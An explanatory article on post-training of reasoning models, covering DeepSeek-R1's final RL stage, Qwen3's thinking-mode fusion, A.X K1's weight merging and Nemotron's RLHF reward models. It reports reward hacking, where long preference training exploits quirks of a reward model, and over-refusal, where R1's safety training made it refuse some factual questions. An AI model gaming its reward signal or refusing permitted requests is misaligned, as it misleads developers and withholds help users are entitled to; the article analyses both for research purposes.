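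DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The model classifies each response separately. It evaluates the whole response, including the trace, because harmful content in the trace is still harmful to someone who reads it. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted the score to reflect how useful the answer was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning.

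### The final RL stage

DeepSeek gives the reward for this stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward comes from rules, as in the earlier RL. The general reward is a reward model's score plus a reward for correct format. The language reward is again the share of the trace written in the target language. In practice, each request gets either the reasoning reward, as with a mathematics problem, or the general reward, as with a request for a letter of condolence.

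General requests also fall into a helpfulness set and a safety set, and only the matching reward model scores the responses in each set. Helpfulness therefore earns no reward on requests from the safety set. If a refusal and a careful, informative answer both count as safe, this reward does little to favor the answer.

Safety training may have made R1 refuse too often. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7 and V3 scored 68.0. In its January 2025 report, DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1's tendency to refuse some questions after safety training, and put R1's accuracy without that training at over 70%. This is one of the few drawbacks of the final stage that DeepSeek measured by leaving out part of the training.

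The model trained only on reasoning problems for the first 1,300 of the stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general requests and the reward models for the last 400. It kept most settings from the first RL stage but lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

The preference training was therefore short. DeepSeek had about 66,000 general questions for helpfulness and another 12,000 for safety. If it kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions per step, 400 steps used at most 12,800 different questions, some of them reasoning problems. The model would then have trained on at most a sixth of the roughly 78,000 general questions.

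### Why DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps

DeepSeek limited the preference training because longer runs led to reward hacking. It had already avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero, partly because a model can learn to exploit them in a long RL run and partly because retraining them to close the loopholes takes more resources and complicates training.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose four responses to the same request have helpfulness scores of 4.6, 4.2, 3.8 and 3.4, and are equal in format and language. Their mean is 4.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.45, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the model improves and the four responses become almost equally good, with scores of 4.06, 4.02, 3.98 and 3.94, the advantages are the same. A gap of 0.04 now has as much influence as a gap of 0.4 had before,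 even if it reflects only a quirk of the reward model.

On checkable problems, the correctness reward stops changing the model once every attempt is right. A reward model almost never gives two different responses the same score, so it keeps changing the model even when there is nothing useful left to learn.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek plotted about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness model. The reward rose while the share of Codeforces programming problems solved on the first attempt fell. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5 and the Codeforces axis from 0.28 to 0.36, so the Codeforces score fell by at most about 8 percentage points, which could still be more than a fifth of the starting score.

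This is good evidence that too much preference training can damage reasoning, but weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense. To show hacking, DeepSeek would need to show, for instance with human ratings, that the model's answers to general requests got worse while the reward model scored them higher. Codeforces problems are a different task, so a model that was truly becoming more helpful, but forgetting how to program because it was practising less, would produce the same two curves. DeepSeek also doesn't report how many reasoning problems the run included, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

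The practical response is much the same either way, which is to stop early and keep reasoning problems in the training mix. DeepSeek publishes no results for 200 or 800 steps, so it's unclear whether 400 was the best choice or just a safe one.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that DeepSeek could use preference rewards only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. That may be part of the explanation, but the Codeforces decline suggests that solid reasoning isn't enough protection, and DeepSeek didn't publish a run with the stages in a different order.

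DeepSeek says it uses SFT for tasks without a reliable reward, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, and RL where exploration can find something better than the examples. It argues that RL alone invites reward hacking on ill-defined tasks, and that a model trained only with SFT can't improve its reasoning by trial and error. DeepSeek made a small exception in the last 400 steps, which apply RL to tasks without a reliable reward.

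### What the two stages changed

The table gives the scores for Dev2, Dev3 and the finished R1, with R1-Zero and V3 for comparison. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
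| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 43.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 36.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 1134 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 49.6 |

Dev3 beats Dev2 by about 6 points on both IFEval and AlpacaEval, and by 2.4 on Arena-Hard. Its largest gain is 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, which DeepSeek attributes to the software engineering examples. None of the reasoning scores fell, so adding general data caused no loss of reasoning skill that these benchmarks could detect.

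Still, Dev3 is 8 to 10 points behind V3 on all three general tests, although some of its general examples came from V3's training data. Perhaps general examples, at 6% of the tokens, were too small a share. V3 had also been through RL after its SFT, and Dev3 had not.

The final stage had a much larger effect. AlpacaEval scores rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard scores by 16.7, which put R1 well ahead of V3 on both. IFEval scores rose by 5.2 points but stayed slightly below V3's. DeepSeek interprets the remaining gap as reflecting its different priorities for the two models.

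Reasoning improved slightly, with gains of under 2 points each on AIME, CNMO and LiveCodeBench and almost no change on GPQA. DeepSeek describes the improvements in mathematics and code as marginal because the model had already had a lot of reasoning RL. That seems right for mathematics, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the same stage. DeepSeek calculated the rating from only ten contests, so some of the rise could be luck. There was no comparable rise on LiveCodeBench, which also uses competitive programming problems.

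The rise on Codeforces doesn't prove that the preference training was harmless, even though Codeforces was where DeepSeek had seen the damage. The 1,300 steps of reasoning RL could have raised the rating by more than 283 points, and the last 400 steps could then have lowered it. Scores from step 1,300 would show whether this happened, but DeepSeek doesn't report any.

R1 finished slightly above R1-Zero on AIME but below it on two other tests. It scored 71.5 on GPQA against R1-Zero's 75.8, a difference that DeepSeek marks as statistically significant, and 78.8 on CNMO against 88.1. Preference training did not cause these gaps, because Dev2 was already behind R1-Zero by 5 points on GPQA and 14 on CNMO before DeepSeek used any preference rewards. The last two stages narrowed both gaps. If alignment did reduce R1's mathematical or scientific skill, it did so earlier, when DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's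 raw reasoning with a more readable kind. R1-Zero's longer training could also explain the difference.

### How far to trust the preference scores

The gains in the table are far too large to be noise, but they may not mean that preference training made R1 much more helpful. The benchmarks resemble the training signal, and the final stage consisted mostly of reasoning RL.

R1's helpfulness reward closely resembles Arena-Hard because the same judging instructions shaped the reward and then graded the finished model. This could raise R1's Arena-Hard score even if DeepSeek trained on none of the benchmark's questions.

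R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, closing 68% of the gap to a perfect score, and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, closing 67%. If R1 had merely learned to satisfy Arena-Hard's instructions, it should have gained more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, which words its instructions differently. The wording that Arena-Hard shares with R1's training therefore probably explains little of the gain.

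The possibility that V3 and the benchmarks' judge may favor similar answers is harder to rule out. Both benchmarks use OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include them deliberately. A judge trained partly on those answers could well give high scores to the same answers as an OpenAI judge, whether or not people agree with either.

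DeepSeek has a better defence against the judges' known bias towards longer answers. The training pairs had balanced lengths, and R1's final answers averaged a moderate 689 tokens on Arena-Hard and 2,218 characters on AlpacaEval. However, DeepSeek doesn't give lengths for Dev3, so R1 could still have gained a little on Arena-Hard by writing more than Dev3.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report suggested that reasoning RL produced much of the improvement, citing R1's lead over V3 on the two preference benchmarks as evidence that large-scale RL brings benefits well beyond reasoning. The stage-by-stage scores DeepSeek published later don't support this very well. When Dev1 went through a full stage of reasoning RL, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 5.7 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8. Another 1,300 steps of similar training are unlikely to have produced the later gains of 25 and 17 points.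 Reasoning RL may have helped Dev3 more because it started with much more general data than Dev1, but the last 400 steps better explain most of the rise.

A program marks IFEval, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. R1's score rose by 5.2 points in the final stage, or about 28 of the test's 541 prompts, and chance could account for part of that rise. DeepSeek attributes R1's IFEval performance to instruction-following data in both the SFT and the RL. So R1 probably got better at something users want, though by much less than the preference benchmarks suggest.

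Human votes provide the best answer to the doubts about judge models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a request, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models based on these votes. People, too, can favor answers because they are long or attractively formatted, so the site also offers a ranking with "style control", which estimates how much such features help a response win and adjusts for them. On January 24, 2025, a few days after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-controlled ranking with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206.

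None of those voters helped train R1, and most had presumably never heard of Arena-Hard's instructions. A model that had only learned to get high ratings from V3 probably would not have tied for first. The adjustment can't remove every way an answer can please readers without helping them, and a ranking from the first days after a release can shift as more votes arrive.

But the votes cover only the finished model, so they show that people liked R1, not whether they would have preferred it to Dev3. R1's strength in mathematics and code could have won it many of those votes. DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled models, but not Dev3, so outsiders can't test how much more people like R1 because of the final stage.

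## Qwen3: combining thinking and non-thinking modes, then general reinforcement learning

DeepSeek offered R1 for reasoning and V3 for ordinary chat, so anyone who wanted both had to run two models. Alibaba's Qwen team tried to combine both uses in one model, Qwen3, released in April 2025. Users can have it write a reasoning trace first or answer directly. The team added this choice after reasoning reinforcement learning (RL), in a fine-tuning stage called thinking mode fusion. They then applied general RL, which trains the model on a broad mix of requests.

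The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) gives scores for one model after reasoning RL, after fusion and after general RL. These scores are easier to interpret than DeepSeek's for R1 because Qwen trained each checkpoint from the previous one, without returning to the base model.

### The four stages

Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through the full pipeline. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters, while Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

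Stage 1 is cold-start SFT. The Qwen team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had known answers or test cases. They dropped any that an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer without step-by-step reasoning, so that the new model wouldn't learn to rely on guessing. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, wrote the solutions. The team removed solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, mixed languages or summaries that didn't match the reasoning. They kept this stage as short as possible to leave RL more room to improve the model's reasoning.

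Stage 2 is reasoning RL with GRPO on only 3,995 problems. The 235-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. R1-Zero took far more steps, but the counts aren't directly comparable because R1-Zero started without SFT and Qwen used large batches with many attempts at each problem.

Stage 3 is thinking mode fusion, and stage 4 is general RL.

### Thinking mode fusion

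Fusion is SFT on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces. Training on new examples could overwrite the reasoning skill that RL has just produced. To guard against this, Qwen had the stage 2 model generate the thinking examples by solving the stage 1 problems again, then used rejection sampling to choose which responses to keep. These examples resemble what the model already writes, so training on them should change it less than training on another model's solutions would.

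The non-thinking examples are more varied, covering code, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, factual questions, role-play and many languages. Qwen checked the quality of these responses against automatically generated checklists. It also included extra translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data.

The thinking and non-thinking examples therefore differ in subject as well as format. Qwen had removed requests for general text from the stage 1 problems, so the thinking examples contain no stories or role-play. Any improvement fusion brings on such requests in thinking mode has to carry over from the non-thinking examples.

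Each training example can include a flag in the user's message or in the system message (the developer's standing instructions). The flag /think precedes a response with a full trace, and /no_think precedes a response whose thinking block is empty. Qwen kept the empty block so that every response has the same format. Thinking is the default, so some thinking examples have no flag. In longer training conversations, Qwen inserted flags at random points and matched each response to the most recent one.

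Suppose a user asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and adds no flag. The model reasons in its thinking block and answers 77. The user then asks for the result as a full sentence, with /no_think at the end, and the model leaves the block empty and writes the sentence. The user then asks for the sum of the primes below 30, again with no flag. The most recent flag is /no_think, so the model should leave the thinking block empty and answer 129. If the user replies "Are you sure?" and adds /think, the model should reason again before confirming 129.

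Developers can also turn thinking off in software (Cho, 2025). When enable_thinking is false, the software writes the empty thinking block itself and the model continues from there, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). This is more reliable than a flag, which the model can fail to follow, but the model can still reason at length in its visible answer.

### The thinking budget

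Fusion also let users limit how long the model thinks. When the thinking reaches a length the user chose, the software stops it, inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must now answer from its thinking so far, and closes the thinking block. The model then writes its final answer.

Qwen never trained the model on interrupted reasoning traces. It attributes the model's ability to answer after one to the fusion of thinking and non-thinking modes, arguing that a model that can answer after a full trace or no trace can also answer after a partial one. On four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, the scores of Qwen3-235B-A22B rose smoothly as the thinking budget increased.

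Those curves show that the budget works in the finished model, but they don't show that fusion is the reason. To establish that, Qwen would need to interrupt the stage 2 model in the same way and find that it handled the interruption worse, but Qwen doesn't report such a test.

### General reinforcement learning

The last stage uses more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. They target five abilities:

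- **Instruction following:** meeting requirements on content, format, length and structured output.
- **Format following:** obeying the /think and /no_think flags and separating the trace from the answer with the right markers.
- **Preference alignment:** being helpful and engaging on open-ended requests, in a natural style.
- **Agent ability:** calling tools correctly over several turns, with feedback from real environments during training.
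- **Specialised scenarios:** for example, answering from retrieved documents without inventing facts.

The list doesn't include harmlessness. The preference data may have included some judgements about harmful responses, but Qwen doesn't say so, and it doesn't describe a safety reward model like the one DeepSeek trained for R1.

Qwen scored the responses in three ways. It used rules for whatever a program can check, such as whether a response has the required format or whether the thinking block is empty after /no_think. Qwen considers well-designed rules precise enough to prevent reward hacking.

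For other tasks, the Qwen team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score each response against a reference answer. This avoids penalising a correct answer for its wording. For example, a strict text match with "the Danube" would reject "the Donau", the river's German name, but a judge model can accept it.

The third kind of reward comes from a reward model trained on human preference data. This model needs no reference answer, so it can score a much wider range of requests. R1's helpfulness reward model was trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgements instead. Qwen's model is at least based on people's choices, though it could still have flaws that RL would exploit.

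Qwen doesn't report how long Qwen3's general RL ran or how many reasoning problems it included, so it's unclear whether long preference training harmed the model's programming performance, as it did R1's.

### What the last two stages changed

The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores in thinking mode after stages 2, 3 and 4. The last column gives the finished model's scores in non-thinking mode. Multi-IF tests instruction following in eight languages, and BFCL v3 is a public test of tool use.

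| Benchmark | Stage 2: reasoning RL | Stage 3: fusion | Stage 4: general RL | Stage 4, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA (in-house) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| LengthCtrl (in-house) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
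| BFCL v3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

IFEval rose by 12 points over the two stages, or about 65 prompts, which is far more than noise. The scores stayed within two points of R1's at the corresponding stages. This match is partly luck, because the two companies used different base models and data. But in both cases the model scored in the low seventies after reasoning RL, and broader SFT and then broader RL each added at least five points.

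The IFEval gain in stage 3 must have come largely from the non-thinking examples, since the thinking examples were all reasoning problems. After that stage, the model scored 78.4 in both modes. DeepSeek wrote reasoning traces for some of R1's general data, but a developer may not need to write them for every kind of request. Qwen didn't test this directly by running fusion without the non-thinking examples.

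Qwen3's Arena-Hard score rose from 86.8 to 93.8, a smaller gain than R1's, because it was already high after reasoning RL, more than 13 points above R1's at the same stage. The cold-start data may explain some of that lead. QwQ-32B, which scored 89.5 on Arena-Hard, wrote the solutions in Qwen3's cold-start data, so Qwen3 could have picked up some of its style of answering. R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero, which scored far lower.

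CounterFactQA tests whether the model identifies false premises in questions instead of inventing answers. The score on this benchmark rose by 18 points over the two stages. The score on ToolUse, which tests whether the model recognises when to call a tool and gets the format and parameters right, rose by 22 points, mostly during general RL.

The ToolUse gain is hard to interpret because BFCL v3 rose by only 1.3 points over the same two stages. ToolUse may put more weight than BFCL v3 on correct formatting. Qwen may also have designed ToolUse around the kinds of task it used in training. Outsiders can't check because ToolUse is an in-house test. The comparison includes four in-house tests, and they account for the two largest gains in thinking mode.

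The fourth in-house test, ThinkFollow, inserts flags into long conversations and measures how often the model uses the right mode. The score rose from 88.7% after fusion to 98.9% after general RL. SFT alone taught the model to switch modes, but not reliably. General RL rewarded the model for using the right mode, which a program can check.

Qwen doesn't report writing or safety scores for each stage. LengthCtrl uses creative writing tasks but scores only how close the text comes to the requested length. Qwen ran two writing benchmarks, but only on the finished models, so the results can't show whether fusion or general RL improved their prose.

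### The losses in mathematics and code

AIME scores fell by 2.4 points over the two stages, and LiveCodeBench scores fell by 2.7. The Qwen team averaged AIME scores over 64 attempts at each problem, so the 1.9-point fall during fusion is probably real. The further 0.5-point fall during general RL could be due to chance.

Qwen doesn't say how many attempts it averaged for LiveCodeBench. If it used only one, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, going by Lambert's noise figure, and only the total fall would be larger than chance could easily explain.

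Qwen conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to handle hard problems. The team accepted this loss in exchange for a more versatile model. That seems a reasonable trade for most users, since the model gained 12 points on IFEval and lost less than three on either reasoning test.

Some evidence suggests that combining the two modes isn't harmful in itself. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) fine-tuned three models from the same base on 80,000 examples each: one on thinking examples, one on non-thinking examples and one on both. In thinking mode, the mixed model performed almost identically to the thinking-only model. This fits Qwen's view that the general tasks caused the loss, although none of these models had skills from large-scale RL that could be lost.

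The larger Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, may not have lost anything on AIME. It scored 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL and 85.7 in its final version. The first score comes from Qwen's account of the RL run, and the test settings may have differed from those of the final evaluation. If the settings were the same, a larger model may be better able to learn general skills without getting worse at mathematics. Qwen doesn't publish a stage-by-stage table for this model.

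Thinking raises the finished 32-billion-parameter model's score by 50 points on AIME but only from 92.8 to 93.8 on Arena-Hard. It lowers the length-control score from 87.3 to 73.5, so a user who wants a 300-word story should probably turn it off.

### Passing both modes to smaller models

Qwen put only its two largest models through all four stages. It used those two to train six smaller models, from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, through what it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

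In the first phase, the teachers answered requests in both modes, and the students learned to reproduce their responses. This gave the students basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes. The second phase was on-policy distillation in both modes, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. The Qwen team says the whole process took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage method.

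The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with RL using only mathematics and code problems. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which had already been through the first phase.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
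| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the compute. That figure doesn't include training the teacher, so the result is mainly useful to developers who already have a stronger model.

Qwen also argues that distillation expands what the student can discover, whereas RL does not. Its evidence is the share of AIME problems that the student solves at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this share from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 exams and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 exams, while RL left both unchanged. Each gain is just one problem, which is too little to support the claim.

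The experiment doesn't cover instruction following or helpfulness, but the finished models' scores suggest that distillation largely preserved both in all but the smallest students. In thinking mode, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 85.0 on IFEval, the same as Qwen3-32B, and the 14-billion-parameter model scores 85.4. Arena-Hard scores depend more on size, falling from 93.8 for Qwen3-32B to 85.8 at 8 billion parameters, 76.6 at 4 billion, and 8.5 at 0.6 billion.

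### Separate models in July 2025

Three months after releasing Qwen3, Qwen dropped the combined design. VentureBeat reported that, after talking with the community, Qwen decided to train separate Instruct and Thinking models "so we can get the best quality possible". It released the 235-billion-parameter Instruct model on July 21 and the Thinking model on July 25, followed by a 30-billion-parameter pair on July 29 and 30 (Willison, 2025).

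Junyang Lin, who had worked on Qwen, writes in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the hard part of merging the modes was the data. A good Instruct model is brief, direct, quick and strict about format, while a good thinking model spends more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. He argues that unless developers curate the combined data carefully, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp and less reliable. He says of Qwen's own attempt, "We did not get everything right."

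There was also a commercial reason, as many customers wanted cheap, fast, predictable answers for large batches of routine work, such as labelling or rewriting text, and had little use for a thinking mode. Interconnects commented at the time that the convenience of serving one model does not justify the technical difficulty of training a hybrid.

Outside measurements support part of Lin's diagnosis. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that a model trained on both thinking and non-thinking examples gave much longer, but also more accurate, answers in non-thinking mode than a model trained only on non-thinking examples. It concluded that current hybrids, including Qwen3, only partly suppress reasoning when thinking is off.

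*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) measured how well Qwen3-4B separates the two modes by counting reflections, the points where a model reconsiders its reasoning. On MATH-500 problems, the model averaged about 1,000 tokens and 0.12 reflections per answer in non-thinking mode, compared with 4,680 tokens and almost 20 reflections in thinking mode. On the harder AIME problems, its non-thinking answers averaged 4,636 tokens and 2.5 reflections. So the modes were well separated on ordinary problems but less so on difficult ones. A little more reasoning on a hard problem isn't obviously a fault, though it costs more for users who pay by the token.

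The separate models scored higher. The new 235-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 83.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, up from the original's 75.2, and 51.8 on LiveCodeBench, up from 32.9. Its score on AIME 2025 was more than double the original's. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested models on business tasks that involve using tools. The new Instruct model came first overall, while the original Qwen3-235B-A22B, in non-thinking mode, did worse than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

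Neither comparison shows that separating the modes caused the improvement. Qwen had three more months to improve its data and training, and Lin says it was revising the data during this period. The new Thinking model also thinks for longer, according to Qwen's model card, which could raise its scores even without the split. A fair test would train one hybrid and two separate models on the same new data. The small experiment in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* comes closest to this, and there the hybrid's thinking mode was no worse.

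### The return to hybrid models

Qwen later returned to combining both modes in one model. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5-4B thinks by default and answers directly if the developer turns thinking off. But the 2-billion-parameter version defaults to non-thinking mode, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7-Max in both modes.

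Qwen3.5 no longer officially supports the /think and /no_think flags. Developers now switch modes with a software setting, so the model doesn't have to track the latest flag in a long conversation. General RL had reduced mistakes in tracking the flag to about 1%.

Qwen3.8 adds a setting for how much effort the model puts into reasoning. The default is "xhigh", according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 Highlights*, and users can lower it to save money. This is close to the team's ideal at the beginning of 2025, which Lin describes as a single model with adjustable effort that could also decide how long to think.

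It's unclear how Qwen overcame the difficulties that led to the split, or whether it did. The Qwen3.5 model card lists the training stages only as "Pre-training & Post-training" and gives no scores for intermediate checkpoints. Still, the return to hybrids suggests that the 2025 problems came from Qwen's data and training at the time, as Lin argues, rather than from something inherent in combining the modes.

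### A.X K1: merging two models and pairing their answers

SK Telecom, a South Korean company, combined the modes differently in A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters. Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the right balance of thinking and non-thinking examples is hard to find, and that each attempt requires another expensive training run. The company's method, Think-Fusion, avoids much of that search by averaging the weights of two finished models.

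SK Telecom fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model on 4.6 million examples with reasoning traces and another on 2.9 million without them. It then combined each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = 0.8 × reasoning model's weight + 0.2 × instruct model's weight

If a weight is 0.50 in the reasoning model and 0.30 in the instruct model, it is 0.46 in the merged model. SK Telecom favoured the reasoning model to preserve its problem-solving ability. The two models can be averaged because they started from the same checkpoint and so remain fairly similar.

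The merged model performed reasonably well but had mode confusion. It could think at length when it was supposed to answer directly, or open a thinking block and never close it. SK Telecom therefore fine-tuned it on what it calls a mode-overlap dataset, in which each prompt appears with both a thinking response and a direct one, so only the user's setting determines which response the model should give. Without this overlap, the model could learn to choose its mode by subject and ignore the setting, for example if every mathematics problem in the data had a thinking trace and every request for a poem had none.

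A final round of RL covered only instruction following, again with each prompt in both modes. Correct responses scored 1 and incorrect ones −1. Misusing the thinking markers subtracted another 1, so a correct answer with an unclosed thinking block scored 0.

SK Telecom says the paired data significantly reduced format errors but gives no error rates from before and after. The finished model has mixed results on instruction following. In thinking mode, it scored 64.7 on IFBench, far ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 (41.5) and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 (43.4), but it trailed both with 80.4 on IFEval, an older test of the same kind. Without scores for the merged model or the model before RL, we can't tell which step helped. A.X K1 also had no reasoning RL before Think-Fusion, so its results don't show whether averaging weights would preserve a skill learned through RL.

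*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, by contrast, found that non-thinking answers were better controlled with unpaired data, where the examples for the two modes came from different questions. The projects' different starting points and aims may explain the disagreement. SK Telecom was repairing a merged model that misused its thinking markers, while the other researchers were training a hybrid from a base model and trying to keep reasoning out of its direct answers. Pairing could help a model use the markers correctly but still cause the style of its traces to appear in its direct answers. Comparing paired and unpaired data on the merged A.X K1 checkpoint, and counting both kinds of error, would help settle the question.

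## Nemotron: preference training placed last, and placed first

DeepSeek and Qwen both did preference training after reasoning RL. Their scores show that a late preference stage can work, but not whether an early one would have worked better, because neither company published a run in the opposite order. Among NVIDIA's open Nemotron models, some had preference training late, some early and some in the middle.

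### Llama-Nemotron and Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA's first open reasoning models followed the same order as R1, with the instruction-following and preference stages after reasoning RL. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three models, with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters, that NVIDIA adapted from Meta's Llama 3 and then trained with SFT and large-scale RL.

Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, has about 32 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. After SFT on more than 18 million examples, NVIDIA ran RL on many tasks at once, including mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following, long documents and tool use. It mixed the tasks because training on one kind at a time often caused losses elsewhere that the model never recovered (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). NVIDIA then used RLHF to improve the model's scores on chat benchmarks.

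NVIDIA followed RLHF with a second round of the joint RL, though, so RLHF wasn't quite the last stage. NVIDIA doesn't explain the choice, but it may have wanted to recover skills that RLHF had weakened.

R1's helpfulness reward model gave each response a single score. NVIDIA instead used a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before it scores anything. Earlier research had found that such models cope better with unfamiliar responses, which makes reward hacking less likely. NVIDIA started from a Qwen3 thinking model with 235 billion parameters and trained it with RL to judge pairs of responses. The model discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its own reward depends on how close it comes to the reference judgements in the data:

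reward = −10 × (format error) − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|

Suppose the reference scores are 4 and 2 and the reference ranking is 2. If the model predicts scores of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3, it is off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking, so its reward is −2. The reference judgements came from two collections of human preferences and a set of synthetic safety examples.

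During RLHF, Nemotron 3 Nano wrote 16 responses to each request. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with its neighbours, which takes 16. Each response was shown first in one of its two comparisons and second in the other, to reduce the judge's bias towards either position. Its base reward was its average score from the two.

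### Controlling length

With this reward alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning trace, which was not included in the reward model's input. NVIDIA therefore doesn't regard it as reward hacking and compares it to the way R1-Zero learned to reason longer on hard problems. But requests for a letter or advice seldom need long reasoning, so the company added an adjustment that compares each response's length with the lengths of the others in its group.

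If four responses have traces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, the shortest gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall proportionally between them, at 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and multiplying by NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.5 gives adjustments of +0.25, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.25. The same calculation applies separately to the length of the final answer. The response with the shortest trace and the one with the shortest answer each earn a further 0.5 if their base reward is in the top fifth of the group.

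Because lengths are compared within a group, responses to a hard request aren't penalised if they are all similarly long. But the gap between the shortest and longest trace is always worth 0.5 points, whether it is 4,000 tokens or 40. The model is therefore still rewarded for trimming responses when they are already nearly equal in length.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during RLHF with no loss of accuracy. It gives no benchmark scores from just before and just after the stage, so we can't tell how much RLHF contributed to the finished model's score of 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the preference benchmark.

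### Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super (2026) is about four times as large, with 120 billion parameters, and it does end with preference training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three RL stages:

1. Joint RL on 21 kinds of task. NVIDIA again found that training on one kind alone caused severe losses on others.
2. RL on software engineering, in which the model repairs real code repositories. These attempts are slow and need long contexts, so they would have held up the rest of the joint training.
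3. RLHF, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

A last step trains only some extra prediction heads that speed up text generation, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

NVIDIA separated software engineering for a practical reason. It explains what RLHF is for, but not why RLHF must come last. The joint stage also used the preference reward model throughout, so Super had already learned a good deal about preferences before RLHF began. The reward model follows written principles, which let NVIDIA steer how Super talks about itself and handles safety.

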